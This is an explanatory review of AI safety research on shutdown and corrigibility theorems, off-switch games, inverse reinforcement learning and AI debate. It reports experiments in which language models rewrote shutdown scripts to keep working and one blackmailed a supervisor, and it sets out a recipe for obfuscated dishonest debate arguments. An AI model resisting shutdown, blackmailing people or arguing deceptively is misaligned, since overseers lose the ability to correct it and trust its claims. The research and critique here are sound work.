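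Much of this follows from how the environments are set up. The tampering step, for example, requires an agent that values the reward signal itself. An agent that judged tampering by its current goal would see no benefit in it. The proposition is still a fair warning about systems that do pursue reward.

Nayebi's design scores the agent separately on five things, in descending order of weight: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower-ranked goals can never outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy his inequalities. An agent that acts without approval then loses 86 points on deference and can gain at most 85 on truth, impact and the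 task combined.

He proves that, for a single step, the best policy meets all the 2015 conditions except the one about successors, which doesn't apply there. That policy asks for approval before every action, which would heavily burden whoever has to approve them. For many steps, he also requires every agent the system creates to inherit the same five scores, and he bounds the chance of a violation in terms of how accurately the system has learned those scores.

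The bound is weak for patient agents. Nayebi's proof can get the required gaps from the weights alone only if each step counts for less than half as much as the step before. Otherwise, it relies on clipping the rewards. The bound also loosens quickly as tasks get longer. If each step counts for 0.4 times as much as the last, ten steps multiply the learning error by more than 6,000, not counting a further constant. Nayebi describes what remains as ordinary machine-learning work, but the difficulty with patience that Thornley identified returns here as a need for extremely accurate learning.

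Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar design in a different way. They first rederive Thornley's results by assuming that a person's preference about shutdown is independent of the task and her instruction. They then drop this assumption and have her preference match her instruction, whether it is "shut down" or "carry on". Obeying takes lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. They concede that this would be hard for a system to learn from examples of people's preferences.

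### Agents that are uncertain what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017, before Thornley's theorems. Unlike those theorems, it assumes that the robot's only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences and that the robot is unsure what they are. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds and decides correctly, deferring is worth 6 on average, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot leaves the switch alone because she would press it only if the action were bad.

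If she decides wrongly half the time, though, deferring is worth only 1, and the robot does better to act. A robot that is already certain what she wants has nothing to learn by asking, so even a small chance that she will err is a reason to act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences. They also point out that companies training language models make people pick the better of two answers even if they find them incomparable. People with such incomplete preferences may choose differently on another day, so the model will underestimate how rational they are.

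Partial information, like the programming errors that Carey examined, can make the robot unwilling to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, even if the person is rational and both want the same thing. Giving the person more information can then make the robot less willing to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, also disputes the original guarantee. The original game shows that an agent can have goals and still want a working off switch, but the result depends on what each side knows and on how well the person judges.

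### Whether the theorems support fears of catastrophe

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Thornley's first theorem but questions how people use it. Anyone who argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe has to answer the objection that people would switch a dangerous system off. Thorstad argues that this requires showing that agents would resist when people ask them to stop because a catastrophe is coming, not just that they often have some preference about the shutdown button.

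The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. Similarly, an urgent request would give an AI evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. An AI that cared about people's wishes would also distinguish between ignoring a request and obeying it, which would violate the condition that it doesn't mind having tampered. The theorem supports a prediction of catastrophe only with the added assumption that the agent is badly confused about people's wishes or largely unconcerned with them.

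Thornley proposes the shutdown button for cases in which attempts to make AI do what people want have failed, so he can't assume that the AI cares about their wishes. Thorstad replies that an agent may often fail to do what people want without being so indifferent that it ignores an emphatic warning of disaster. Their real disagreement is about what training produces, which no theorem about preferences can settle. Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't establish the danger, but they can still guide the design of agents, as Thornley intended.

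Thorstad makes a stronger objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Suppose the agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move to states it has never visited, including one to which it can keep returning. If the agent is patient enough, then for each reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the off state and the recurring state gives one that doesn't. With enough recurring states, shutdown becomes arbitrarily unlikely. But the equal-likelihood assumption implies that an agent learns nothing from training about situations it hasn't met. Thorstad points out that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

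### Experiments with language models

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by rewriting the shutdown script. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

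Instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when the message added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work, and 2% when the message said that this instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed less when the instruction was in the system prompt, which usually outranks a user's message.

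In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team examined the same kind of test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that it also disappeared in three leading models when the team told them that people would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

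Not everyone accepts that the instructions were merely ambiguous. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* suggested that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not give this enough weight to override an explicit order. The reply distinguished a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from one that has learned in training to preserve itself in general. The tests fit the first explanation and don't require the second, though they can't rule the second out.

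They also cover only one task, in which nothing harmful was at stake, as Thorstad stresses. He mentions a different experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and blackmailed him. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which should widen the range of tasks tested.

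None of these results could refute Thornley's theorems, which only show what follows if an agent meets their conditions. High resistance to shutdown doesn't confirm that a model meets those conditions, since a model told to finish its task may just be following that instruction. The effect of the wording shows that these models' behaviour towards shutdown depends heavily on what people have asked for, as the designs of Benavoli and colleagues require.

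Testing the conditions themselves would take different experiments. To find out whether a model's preferences are complete, a researcher could find a short run and a long run between which it shows no preference, improve one slightly, and see whether the model then prefers the improved run. To test the link with patience, the researcher could increase the amount of work the model must give up to prevent a shutdown and record the most it gives up.

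## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes

The robot in the off-switch game defers to a person because it is unsure what she wants. To become more useful, it has to learn what she wants, and the obvious evidence is her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards.

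Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. Biologists have since used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using IRL to copy a skill from using it to learn what the demonstrator wants. Whether the inferred rewards are her real ones matters a great deal for the second use but not much for the first.

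The most demanding version is ambitious value learning, which aims to infer a utility function that a powerful AI could safely maximise. *What is ambitious value learning?*, from a 2018 series of forum posts, assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and data. The data can include what a person would do in a simulated world with false memories of her life. Even then, the problem is unsolvable without an assumption about how people make mistakes.

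### Why watching more does not help

Ng and Russell already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a person's rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best, so no observation can rule it out, but this ambiguity is harmless because the person's preferences keep the same order. A commuter who drives the same road every day is harder to interpret, because she may like the view or be avoiding a hill on the other road. Watching her in other towns would show which. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that ambiguity like the commuter's disappears once an observer has seen optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments.

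That remedy works only for people who always do what is best for them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes she is rational would have to conclude that she wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it.

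If an AI doesn't know in advance how rational a person is, her behaviour is compatible with any values, and watching her in more situations need not narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) presented this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2018.

Christiano had described the same difficulty in 2015, without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it need only find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thought even this problem was still wide open. He also explained why predicting people more accurately doesn't avoid it. An AI that predicts a person perfectly can imitate her, but to do better than she does, it must identify which of her choices are mistakes.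 He called the model of these errors "the main affair".

### The proof

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- Her policy, π, is what she does in every possible situation.
- Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1.
- Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her skill and all her biases and errors.

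A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The AI in the proof knows π completely, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching. It only has to split π into p and R.

The first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a method can't learn anything without assumptions.

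Suppose a woman always chooses cake over salad. The table gives five explanations of her choice. In the fourth, she would be better off with salad, but she adds 0.6 to the score of anything sweet when she chooses. This raises cake's score from 0.3 to 0.9, above salad's 0.8.

| Explanation | How she chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What an AI would serve to maximise her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
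| Perfectly rational | Highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| No preferences | Cake, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Weakness for sweets | Highest reward after adding 0.6 for sweetness | 0.3 | 0.8 | Salad |
| The same, reversed | Changes the sign of every reward, then chooses as above | −0.3 | −0.8 | Cake |

All five predict the same behaviour. The first three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate explanations, and anyone can construct them for any policy. An AI that believed the anti-rational explanation would recommend salad here, as would one that believed she had a weakness for sweets, but it would also oppose everything else she does. If she always fastened her seat belt, it would leave the belt undone.

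An observer can always explain a new fact by adding a detail to her values or to her biases. One observer might take the seat belt as evidence that she values a long life and that eating cake is a lapse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2019 paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2020) that someone who assumes perfect rationality can conclude instead that she dislikes violent accidents but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes.

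An AI that guesses a person's values wrongly can lose them much of the reward they could have had. Regret is the difference between the best reward an AI could have obtained for someone and the reward it did obtain. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an AI with no information about the true reward function can't guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. If the woman values cake at 1 and salad at −1, serving salad has a regret of 2, the worst possible in this example. Serving cake has the same regret if her values are reversed. Choosing by coin toss has an average regret of 1 in both cases, and choosing with any other odds has a higher average regret in one of them. In general, the regrets of a course of action under a reward function and under its reverse add up to the worst regret for that function, so at least one of the two must be half that worst regret or more.

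Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. Behaviour is a fact about the world, but calling an action a mistake is a judgement about what the person should have done.

### Why simplicity does not identify her values

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can tell this theory from general relativity, but the choice doesn't matter in practice because both make the same predictions. With explanations of a person's behaviour, the choice does matter. An AI that maximises the wrong reward function will treat the person differently from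 one that maximises the right one, even if it predicts her behaviour perfectly.

The main part of the 2017 paper therefore concerns whether a preference for simplicity would help. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. The argument then has four steps:

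1. Any compatible planner and reward function contain the policy, since running one on the other produces it. If that takes 100 bits of extra code, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into each degenerate explanation. For the rational one, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then picks the highest. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
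3. Reversing an explanation takes two changes of sign, so a sensible account of her values and its exact opposite have nearly the same length.
4. A sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, because it contains information that the policy doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any programming language in which the operations involved are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with reasons. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify hundreds of such effects. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known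 betting puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An account of a person's mistakes therefore contains information about whoever judged them to be mistakes.

Simplicity fails badly only if the degenerate explanations are shorter than the sensible one, as the fourth step conjectures. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so if reversing the signs adds ten bits, the prior makes the sensible account about a thousand times more likely than its opposite. The conjecture would be false if the brain stored values and planning separately, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might then already contain the sensible account. The evidence for the conjecture is good but indirect.

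### Objections to the simplicity argument

The length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of a person is written as "0" and all others are enormously long, and the argument would fail in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to apply a planner to a reward function or change a sign. Ordinary programming languages qualify. The objection also doesn't help anyone build an AI, because designing the special language would require already knowing the correct explanation.

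Another proposal is to judge explanations by their running time as well as their length. The rational explanation is slow because it has to run the woman's whole policy ten times to compare ten dishes. But the explanation without preferences runs as fast as the policy itself. The other two explanations can be made fast if the planner has access to the reward function's code, because it can then find the policy inside and run it once. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three explanations, but not a mixture that treats the person as rational in half of all situations and as having no preferences in the rest.

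One of the paper's three anonymous reviewers (NIPS, 2018) praised its quality and originality. Another complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without involving any humans, and that existing methods perform well enough even though nobody can guarantee that they recover the true reward. The complaint about existing methods is fair for those that copy a skill, but it doesn't apply to an AI meant to improve on people's choices.

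The third reviewer, the most searching, argued that the no-free-lunch theorem was essentially the same as one Everitt and colleagues had proved a year earlier, with a planner in place of a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer saw the simplicity result as the real contribution but had two objections to the version under review. It assumed without justification that a sensible explanation was complex even for someone who knew the policy. It also depended on a constant with no upper bound, and if that constant was large, the degenerate explanations would only be among an enormous number of "simplest" ones. The reviewer found the reply about the no-free-lunch theorem convincing and raised the score. The paper's later text drops the theorem that depended on the complexity assumption and states the claim as a conjecture.

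### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The two researchers call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards a person is likely to have. They end their paper with "This is no reason for despair" and recommend looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let an AI infer the rest from data.

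*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey by Shah, lists several assumptions an AI could make, including that people tend to do what they say they value, or that lying about values resembles lying about facts. A commenter on the survey suggested that people understand each other by simulating others on similar brains, which would explain why they are worse at understanding people whose minds differ greatly from their own. The survey also explains why it isn't enough for the AI to remain uncertain. Once it has all possible evidence, it will maximise the average of the remaining reward functions. If it thinks the woman is equally likely to be rational or anti-rational, the average reward for cake is (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, so it has learned nothing about what she wants for lunch.

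The theorem concerns only behaviour, so another option is to examine the person's thoughts. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. An observer who could follow her thoughts could distinguish these cases, because she is calculating odds in the first and reading Bob's face in the second. But the observer would still have to know which patterns in her brain stand for "cards" and "Bob", which takes further assumptions.

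Armstrong pursued this idea in a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute (2019), introducing its podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, describes the plan as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inferring but people supply the right assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis. It starts from comparisons people make in their minds, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent, combining its contradictory and incomplete preferences, and its preferences about those preferences, into one utility function. Armstrong, one of the theorem's two authors, therefore kept the goal of inferring people's preferences but gave up the premise that behaviour is the only evidence for them.

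Even with a correct account of a person's values, an AI that knows she often fails to get what she wants can score higher by taking over her decisions or changing how she thinks. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding, and note that their formalism has no notion of self-determination that would count against it.

### An attempt to learn people's biases

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases along with her goals, given some weak starting assumption. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some simulated people were short-sighted, some overestimated or underestimated their chance of success, and some gave in to temptation. A person of the last type would choose two chocolates in 31 days over one in 30 days, but take the single chocolate once day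 30 arrived. There were twelve types in all, including a fully rational person and a version of each whose choices were partly random.

The network inferred the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour for each type. The researchers then worked out the best route for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected.

| What the method assumed about people | Average share of the maximum reward |
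|---|---|
| Their rewards are known for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| They are close to rational | 86.4% |
| They choose better actions more often, with random errors | 79.7% |
| They are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Only that they plan the same way in similar tasks | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. When the network started with no assumption about how rational people are, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet it predicted 72.4% of a rational person's moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the network that started by assuming people were close to rational. It had learned a planner and a reward function that together fitted the person well, but the reward function was useless without the planner.

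The two best methods show that modest assumptions can be enough, at least in a simple world. Shah told Filan that he had expected knowing some of the rewards to help much more than it did. Researchers can sometimes get such knowledge in practice. Filan pointed out that economists sometimes pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly double the chance of winning. The researcher still has to assume that people want to win.

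Shah and colleagues learned the planner with a neural network that could only approximate good planning, and they concluded that the resulting loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. When they tested an exact planner that assumed rationality on a rational person, it scored 98.1%, against 86.9% and 88.5% for the two best learning methods. The full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner also did well with biased people whose choices weren't random, but it scored only 8.7% with a rational person who made random errors. Its average over all twelve types of person was 71.9%, well below both learning methods. The researchers stress that these results come from simulated people in small grids, and real people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks.

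### How wrong a model of people can be

Since every method needs some model of human error, and every such model is partly false, researchers began to ask how much error IRL can tolerate. Most IRL methods assume that people are either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often:

Probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action).

The higher β is, the more consistently the person picks the best action. If β is assumed to be 1 and the woman chooses cake four times out of five, cake works out to be worth 1.4 more to her than salad. If β is really 2, the difference is only 0.7, but she still prefers cake. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that an error in β, however large, does no serious harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown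 that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error, while the assumption of perfect rationality is robust to none.

Other errors are more dangerous. Both papers show that all the standard models can go wrong if the AI is even slightly mistaken about how much a person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world, because many rewards can cancel out. Suppose a woman doesn't care about the toss of a fair coin, but the AI believes the coin lands heads 51% of the time. It could infer that heads is worth 4,900 to her and tails −5,100, because these average zero under that belief. With a fair coin, the same rewards average −100, so an AI that later corrected its belief would work hard to protect her from a toss she doesn't mind.

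These results describe what can happen in the worst case. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of people caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced them. If that holds generally, adding more psychology to the models is worthwhile even though they will never be exact. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that an AI can also make serious mistakes by misjudging which options a person had. For example, if the woman took cake because the salad had run out, we can't tell from her choice which she prefers.

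Irrationality can even help an observer infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing whether to walk past a hole towards one of two rewards. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward was larger, so her behaviour wouldn't reveal which she preferred. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that she is an optimist, so the example depends on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

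### Preference training and recent work

Companies that train language models have long relied on a version of the Boltzmann model. People compare two answers, and a second model learns to score answers so that

Probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If three out of four people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be 1.1 higher than B's. The formula treats the fourth person's choice as random error. But if A contains a mistake that most people overlook, the formula counts their error as evidence that A is better, and the language model learns to write more answers like A. Preference training avoids the theorem's conclusion by assuming that people usually choose the better answer, and this assumption is weakest where people can't judge the answers.

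*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that a single score leaves out the possibility that some values can't be compared. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related point with the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. A utility function can record that she values both, but not that one is the reason for the other. An AI that knew the reason could work out what she would want if the vaccine stopped working.

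Researchers were still working on the original ambiguity in 2025, in papers including *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). *Supervised Reward Inference* cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the point that neither behaviour nor simplicity is enough to recover someone's preferences in general. It also describes work that uses tasks with known rewards to estimate how people behave, much as Shah and colleagues did. One study it cites estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle.

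### Why some researchers lost interest in ambitious value learning

The theorem contributed to a change of direction. Shah's 2018 survey gives it as one of two reasons why ambitious value learning is so hard. The other is that any specific model of human error will be wrong. The survey belongs to the series *Value Learning*, which, according to its introduction, responds to this difficulty by asking why an AI should have a utility function in the first place. A reply in the discussion below the survey goes further, leaning towards the view that "expected explicit utility maximizers are the wrong framework".

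Shah told Filan in December 2020 that when he began the work on biases, he thought a superintelligent system would be an expected utility maximiser, so the task was to give it the right utility function. "I just wouldn't agree with this now," he said. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he wouldn't bet on his paper mattering for the alignment of highly capable AI. He preferred an assistant that reads, asks questions and checks its plans with people, and thought inference from behaviour would make up much less than a fifth of what it did.

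This is the best available statement from someone who moved away, and neither the theorem nor large language models fully explain it. Shah knew the theorem and had shown experimentally that its effect was real, but he said he changed his mind because he no longer believed in the kind of AI that would need a complete utility function. Large language models can't be the whole explanation, since the doubts in the series date from 2018 and Shah's interview took place almost two years before ChatGPT's release. They probably did draw researchers towards preference training later, since it offered a practical method and immediate results. That is an inference from the timing, and one researcher's account can't establish why a whole field changed.

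Inferring values from behaviour fails the first test for an abandoned agenda, because work on it never stopped. The theorem ruled out one formulation, in which an AI learns what people want from their behaviour without any assumptions about their mistakes. Armstrong later looked for evidence inside people's minds, Shah and colleagues tried weak assumptions about rationality, and Skalse and Abate calculated how wrong such assumptions can be before they mislead.

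## The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate

Preference training is unreliable when people can't tell which of two answers is better. For such cases, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training reinforces the behavior that wins. After training, the debates are no longer necessary, because the model should directly give the answer it could defend.

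In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible points and replies, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If a strong opponent chose that path because it looked like the weakest part of the argument, and the argument survived, the judge has some evidence that it would also hold up on the branches she didn't see. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can tell which of two professionals won by counting the score, without being able to judge their moves.

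Debate works only if, in the paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues ran a small test of this. They trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the program chose the honest debater's digit on 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The result is encouraging, but neither debater could lie about a pixel, and each debate revealed only six pixels.

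### What perfect debaters could settle

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to settle them. Each class below contains the ones above it:

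| Class | Questions it contains |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can answer them in polynomial time. |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. |
| MA (Merlin–Arthur) | As NP, but the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. |

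A judge working alone can settle questions in P, and a judge who checks a single expert's proof can settle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range, for instance four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The opponent challenges the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13. The debater then divides that half the same way, and after four rounds the two disagree about one number, say 15, which the judge can check. For numbers up to 1,000 binary digits long, the debate takes only about 1,000 rounds.

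But the opponent has to know in every round which half contains the error. For the longer range, the best counting method the paper cites would need roughly 2^500 steps, far more than any computer could perform. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, calling the complexity results "analogies only" and asking for richer models in which debaters have limited computing power and judges make mistakes.

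### Debates between people

Language models in 2019 were too weak to debate hard questions, so OpenAI used people as debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work from the second half of that year. Debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued in front of judges who didn't, to model the gap between an advanced AI and its supervisors. In one typical puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater was honest and the other had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

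They also said that a negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem showing that debate is impossible for some class of questions, but that a dishonest strategy that reliably won would also count.

Debates in free text failed even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers then changed the rules to deal with one fault after another:

- **Evasion.** Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. Under the new rules, each side sets out a few explicit claims, the other side objects to some of them, and the next round is only about one of those objections.
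- **Ambiguity.** In a puzzle about icebergs, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to include a pocket of air in one part of the argument and to exclude it in another. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved just after the original statement. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.
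- **Looping.** A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. The researchers made debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who heads for a real error earns the payment back on reaching it, and one who attacks a sound argument never does.

Cross-examination also strengthened the theory of debate. It makes a debater commit to every detail of an argument far too long to write out, which lets perfect debaters settle any question in NEXP.

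Each of these repairs lets the honest debater lead the judge to the error, but only if the debater knows where it is.

### How to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the problem they couldn't fix. In an obfuscated argument, a long chain of steps leads to a false conclusion, and almost all of the steps are correct. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The post gives a recipe for constructing one:

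1. Choose a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it would help your case if the judge accepted it, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend both of those claims in the same way, and keep going.

The post also applies the recipe to formal logic. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to prove a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Splitting each claim again gives four claims, one of which is wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the honest debater can say only that each is 99.9%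 likely to be true.

The post's other example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors other than itself, and supports this with a standard test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there is none below some number X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. (The post omits the square-root limit, but without it the honest debater would know to attack the second claim, because the larger prime is above the square root.) If X is well chosen, each claim is equally likely to be the false one, and anyone who could reliably tell which it is would be well on the way to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere but is too long to search.

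Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. If a debater knows where the flaw is, the debate can halve the argument ten times, leaving the judge one step to check. If nobody knows, the judge can only check steps at random. Checking ten different steps gives a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and a 95% chance requires checking 950, which is almost as much work as checking the whole argument.

Changing who bears the burden of proof doesn't help. Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw, so obfuscated arguments won. If the judge instead rejects every long argument that she hasn't fully checked, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish, as it often does. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out an honest answer to one of the physics puzzles, they had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it.

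### How strong the evidence was

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA-2048 argument would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence that there isn't one. They relied on the physics puzzles, where the good and bad arguments looked more alike. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had been studying.

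Barnes and her collaborators hadn't systematically tested whether people can distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. When a reader asked, they said they hadn't shown the arguments to other experts. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that they had "eyeballed" the examples and that the result was "really not very solid". She wanted someone to check it, but warned that if people failed to produce good obfuscated arguments, that would prove little, since people rarely argue this way and an AI trained to win debates would get plenty of practice.

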